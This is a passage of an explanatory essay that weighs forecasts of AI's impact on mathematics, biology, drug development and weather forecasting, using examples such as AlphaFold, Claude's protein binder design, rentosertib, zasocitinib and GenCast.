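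The Riemann proof is hard to understand. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and ended up with more than 250,000 pages of "unreadable travesty of slop". At five minutes a page, reading it would take about ten years of full-time work. Mathematicians value proofs largely for ideas they can use elsewhere, and they can get few from a text nobody can read. Someone may yet find a short version, perhaps with AI's help.

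Credit is also disputed. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes the argument over Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says that OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The two mathematicians have since published a stronger result, which needs no outside force. Disputes over credit predate AI. Daily Baltic reports that Grigori Perelman, who solved the only Millennium problem settled before 2026, turned down the prize money partly because Richard Hamilton was not given a share. But agents that draw on everything their developers can access will make it harder to establish who had an idea first.

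Owen expected new mathematics to take years to reach applied research, and the two famous proofs give little reason to doubt this. For example, some fast tests for prime numbers have a guarantee that depends on a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, but cryptographers have relied on close relatives of those tests for decades without a proof. Engineers will simulate air and water as before, because the force in OpenAI's proof is a mathematical construction that no aircraft will encounter. A better algorithm could spread much faster, because programmers can put it into software as soon as it beats the old one in practice.

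## Molecular biology and weather forecasting

Owen expects AI to speed up the early, desk-based stages of molecular biology by 2030 but to have much less effect on the medicines people can buy, because only experiments can show whether a new molecule does anything useful in a living body. Weather forecasts can be checked much sooner, within days, and AI was already beating conventional methods at many forecasting tasks when Owen wrote.

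### Tools and assistants in biology

Owen treats specialised tools separately from general assistants. The best known of these tools is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. For many well-studied proteins, its predictions are nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements. It has predicted over 200 million structures, and more than 3 million researchers use it, according to Fortune (2026). It is less accurate for proteins that have no fixed shape and for groups of proteins that work together.

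General assistants are language models that search the literature, interpret results and suggest why an experiment failed. In 2025 Owen thought they mostly worked as articulate but error-prone search engines, and the most impressive results in biology had come from tools.

Owen's main benchmark for tools is PoseBusters, which tests whether a program can predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, binds to a protein. A prediction usually counts as correct if the molecule's atoms are on average within two ten-billionths of a metre of their measured positions. Owen used only results in which the program had to find the binding site itself, and he expected AI to solve the benchmark within a few years. But PoseBusters includes only pairs that are already known to bind. A chemist looking for a drug first needs to know whether a molecule binds at all, and AI models barely did better than chance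 on a test of that question by the company Leash Bio.

Owen was less sure about interactions between two proteins. He thought it plausible that by 2030 AI would predict them fairly well for randomly chosen proteins, but he had no standard benchmark to extrapolate from, and existing programs predicted too many interactions that don't exist. These false positives are a serious problem because most pairs of proteins don't interact. If 1,000 pairs out of a million do, a program that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will predict 900 real interactions and 9,990 false ones, so only about one in twelve of its predictions will be right.

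Designing a new protein that binds to a chosen target is easier in one respect, because the designer can try many designs and keep whichever works. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of its designs bound, compared with 10–15% in a typical project. This work used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. Owen discussed protein design under specialised tools, so a general assistant doing it blurs his distinction between the two, though he did suggest that the best assistants might learn to use such tools themselves.

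Biologists disagree about how much this success means for the rest of their field. In Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, Abhishaike Mahajan says binder design was perhaps "kind of solved" with BindCraft, an earlier design program. The interviewer brings up an essay in which Claus Wilke argues that biologists still can't predict much of anything. Both may be right, because a protein that sticks to its target in a test tube may still be useless or harmful in a patient.

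To forecast progress in AI assistants, Owen relied on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about wet-lab procedures. A typical question describes a flawed procedure and its disappointing result, then asks how to fix it. Language models had already done well on multiple-choice tests of this kind, so Owen used a version with open answers. He expected AI to solve it by 2030, though with large uncertainty. An AI with a perfect score would be useful to a student whose experiment had failed, but the cause could also be a contaminated sample or a faulty machine, which the written procedure wouldn't reveal. Owen also pointed out that no benchmark fully covers proposing hypotheses and choosing the experiments to test them.

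### Data, experiments and trials

AlphaFold's developers could train it on a large public archive of protein structures that experimenters had built up over decades, an advantage most biological tools lack. Owen quotes a US National Academies report that describes most other life-science data as fragmented and scarce. Several organisations have started collecting data specifically to train AI, but he considers it an open question whether other problems will suit this approach as well as protein structure did.

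Predictions also need checking in a wet lab, though better ones reduce the work. If each design has a 10% chance of binding and the chances are independent, a biologist who tests ten designs has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works. At 22%, the low end of Claude's range, the chance is 92%. At the old rate of 10%, the biologist would have to test about 24 designs to have the same chance. Owen gives the example of the malaria researcher Matthew Higgins, whose team had struggled for years to work out a protein's structure before AlphaFold's prediction helped them determine it. He concedes that such stories can't show how much time AI saves on average.

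Clinical trials and approval follow the laboratory work and typically take eight years. The table shows how different improvements would affect a hypothetical drug that takes six years to discover.

| Change | Discovery (years) | Trials and approval (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Discovery 20% more productive | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 0.6 | 8 | 8.6 |
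| Trials and approval in one year | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The second row assumes a 20% productivity gain, the top of Owen's 10–20% range for desk-based work, and applies it to laboratory work as well. Even with that generous assumption, patients would get the drug only a year earlier.

Owen sees more potential in the longer term. He cites a study that found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a completely new drug target and the first clinical trials, so six years is short for such work and there is a lot of time to save. Better molecules might also fail less often. About half of drugs fail at each of the three trial phases, so roughly one in eight gets through all three (0.5³ = 12.5%). If 60% passed each phase, more than one in five would (0.6³ = 21.6%), and companies would spend much less on failures.

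### Which drugs will arrive by 2030

Owen predicts that few if any drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited from the AI tools of 2025, because those drugs were already in trials. Owl Posting's essay *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* makes a similar argument. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Two drugs could soon change that, depending on what people mean by "AI-designed".

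Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. In a trial against an existing drug of the same type, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, while the older drug did so for 13.9% (Stein Gold, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, 2026). The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

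Drug Target Review attributes zasocitinib to "artificial intelligence-assisted, structure-based design". Schrödinger, the software company that helped design the drug, gives a more specific account in *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*. Its scientists joined the biotechnology company Nimbus Therapeutics on the project in 2016. They wanted to block one protein, TYK2, without blocking close relatives whose binding sites are almost identical. To choose between candidate molecules, they used large-scale physics-based simulations, which calculate how a small change to a molecule affects how strongly it binds. The most important part of this computer-aided design isn't AI in the sense that Owen's forecasts use. If the FDA approves the drug on schedule, it will reach the market about eleven years after the partnership began. At the same speed, a project that began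 in 2025 would finish in 2036.

Rentosertib has a much better claim to the label. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick out a protein called TNIK as a target and to generate a molecule that blocks the protein. It also used AI to predict how trials would turn out, according to McTiernan (2026) in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*. Biologists had long known about TNIK, as the drug's researchers note in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, so the AI linked a familiar protein to this disease.

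In an earlier trial with 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But the patients were divided among several groups, and the trial was mainly meant to test safety. The new trial will follow 320 patients in China for a year each. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September 2026, so the trial can't finish before late 2027. Approval by 2030 is possible if the trial goes well.

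That outcome would be compatible with Owen's prediction, because Insilico designed the drug with tools that predate 2025. It would be harder to reconcile with the statement in the full Epoch AI report that AI contributions are unlikely to lead to approved products by 2030 under current regulation. Owen notes that some drugs already count as "AI-enabled" if the term covers older methods. Owen's narrower prediction is the better forecast, and nothing that happened by December 2026 contradicts it.

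The next group of drugs is still at an early stage. IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 count of 117 AI-assisted drug candidates that had entered human trials. Only eight had completed Phase 2, when researchers first seriously test whether a drug works. Dubach observes that Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off that applies AlphaFold to drug design, leads on computational benchmarks but not in clinical trials. In February 2026 it still hoped to begin its first human trials by the end of the year.

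### The dispute over speed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects biology to move much faster than Owen does. In the 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50–100 years of biomedical progress in five to ten. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of the results Amodei imagines, including the elimination of most cancers and the prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious diseases. Amodei describes AI as a virtual biologist that designs and directs experiments, a much more capable system than the assistants in Owen's forecast. Anthropic has since adopted the similar goal of shortening the whole process of life sciences research and development tenfold, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026).

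Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist and longtime writer on drug discovery, has long doubted comparisons between biology and computing. When Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, urged drug companies to imitate the chip industry, Lowe replied that people had built chips and understood their rules, whereas biology had evolved over billions of years. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) applies the same argument to AI. IntuitionLabs reports that Lowe also says AI has done little to solve two central problems, choosing the right target and predicting what will be toxic to people. If a company picks the wrong target, even a perfectly designed molecule will fail, possibly after years of trials. Santoro (2026) similarly argues that finding molecules was never the expensive, failure-prone part of making a medicine.

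Trials are the main constraint, as the invented example shows. Making discovery ten times faster still leaves a total of 8.6 years, so a tenfold gain overall would require much shorter trials. Amodei suggested in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Some optimism is statistically sound, because the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the size of the benefit. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients.

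But trials also have to test safety. However well a drug works, researchers need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Takeda, zasocitinib's developer, tested it on nearly that many. Some benefits also take time to appear. The rentosertib trial, for example, will compare how fast lung capacity declines over a year in patients on the drug and patients on a placebo.

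Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies to Amodei that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to faster trials. Companies have to recruit patients at many hospitals and work out what regulators want. An extract in Marginal Revolution's 2026 post of the same title adds that AI needs rich data from early human studies before it can design much better drugs. If so, slow trials also delay the improvements in drug design that are supposed to make trials faster.

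Owen's view is closer to Lowe's on the years to 2030 and to Amodei's on what might follow. He expects early research to accelerate substantially and thinks AI might eventually raise success rates or allow new kinds of treatment that regulators can approve faster. He cites mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can update each year without repeating the whole process. The drugs of 2026 support Owen's caution about this decade but are weak evidence against Amodei, whose prediction assumes AI that can do a biologist's whole job.

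### Weather forecasting

Conventional forecasters estimate the current state of the atmosphere and use a supercomputer to calculate step by step how it will change under the laws of physics. GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, learns from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change. Nobody has ever measured the whole atmosphere at once, so GenCast is trained on reconstructions, which scientists make by combining old readings from weather stations, balloons and satellites with a physics-based model that fills the gaps.

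GenCast was trained on about 40 years of these reconstructions. It uses the two latest states of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart, to turn random noise into a plausible state for 12 hours later. Thirty such steps produce a 15-day forecast. Starting again with different noise gives another forecast, and if 15 out of 50 forecasts show a storm, the estimated chance is 30%.

Owen reports that AI methods can beat conventional ones by 10–30% on important variables such as temperature, wind and rainfall. They also need little computing power. Google DeepMind trained GenCast in five days on 32 of its specialised chips. One chip produces a forecast in eight minutes, so fifty forecasts take under seven hours on one chip, or eight minutes on fifty chips. The leading physics-based systems occupy whole supercomputers for hours, but GenCast depends on them for its training data and the starting point for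 each forecast.

Weather agencies have adopted AI much faster than drug companies could. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed in December 2025. One of its AI models needs 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional equivalent. The AI model predicted the paths of tropical storms better at longer range, but its first version was worse at predicting their strength.

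Owen expects the next advances in weather forecasting to come from better calibration, especially for rare events, and from new kinds of data. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Calibration matters, for example, to a fruit grower who can spend $1,000 to prevent $5,000 of frost damage. The grower should protect the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 20%, but would wrongly leave it unprotected if the forecast was 10% and the true chance was 30%.

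The 2025 hurricane season was an early test of Owen's optimism about AI weather forecasting. Google DeepMind built a model for the season, trained on records of nearly 5,000 past storms and on reconstructions of past weather. A preliminary analysis by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami found that it predicted the paths of Atlantic storms better than the main physics-based models. Its average error five days ahead was about 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American model. One season contains few storms, but the result fits Owen's view that extra data would improve forecasts.

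AI forecasts are less accurate for weather unlike anything in the model's training data. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from one model's training data and found that it then badly underestimated such storms. When they removed them from only one ocean, the model could still apply what it had learned from storms in other oceans. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several AI models with Europe's leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model was more accurate, and the AI models tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be. The tests didn't cover every newer system that, like GenCast, produces many possible forecasts, but they give agencies a good reason to keep running physics-based models alongside AI. This weakness affects the forecasts people most need, and a warming climate will bring more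 heat records.

Better observations might help, but Owen expects access to be a problem. Some field instruments upload their readings only every few weeks, which is often enough for research but too late for the next day's forecast. New networks of sensors need funding, cooperation between institutions and sometimes permission to install equipment. Researchers who have the data can experiment cheaply, so Owen expects many more people to be able to work on forecasting methods.

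The benefits also depend on what people do with a forecast. Owen cites an estimate that better hurricane forecasts saved the United States $70 billion between 2007 and 2020. Power companies, farmers and emergency services already plan around the weather, so they can use a more accurate forecast without changing much. A reliable warning of a 15% chance of flooding in ten days is harder to use, because officials first have to decide how likely a flood must be before they evacuate people.
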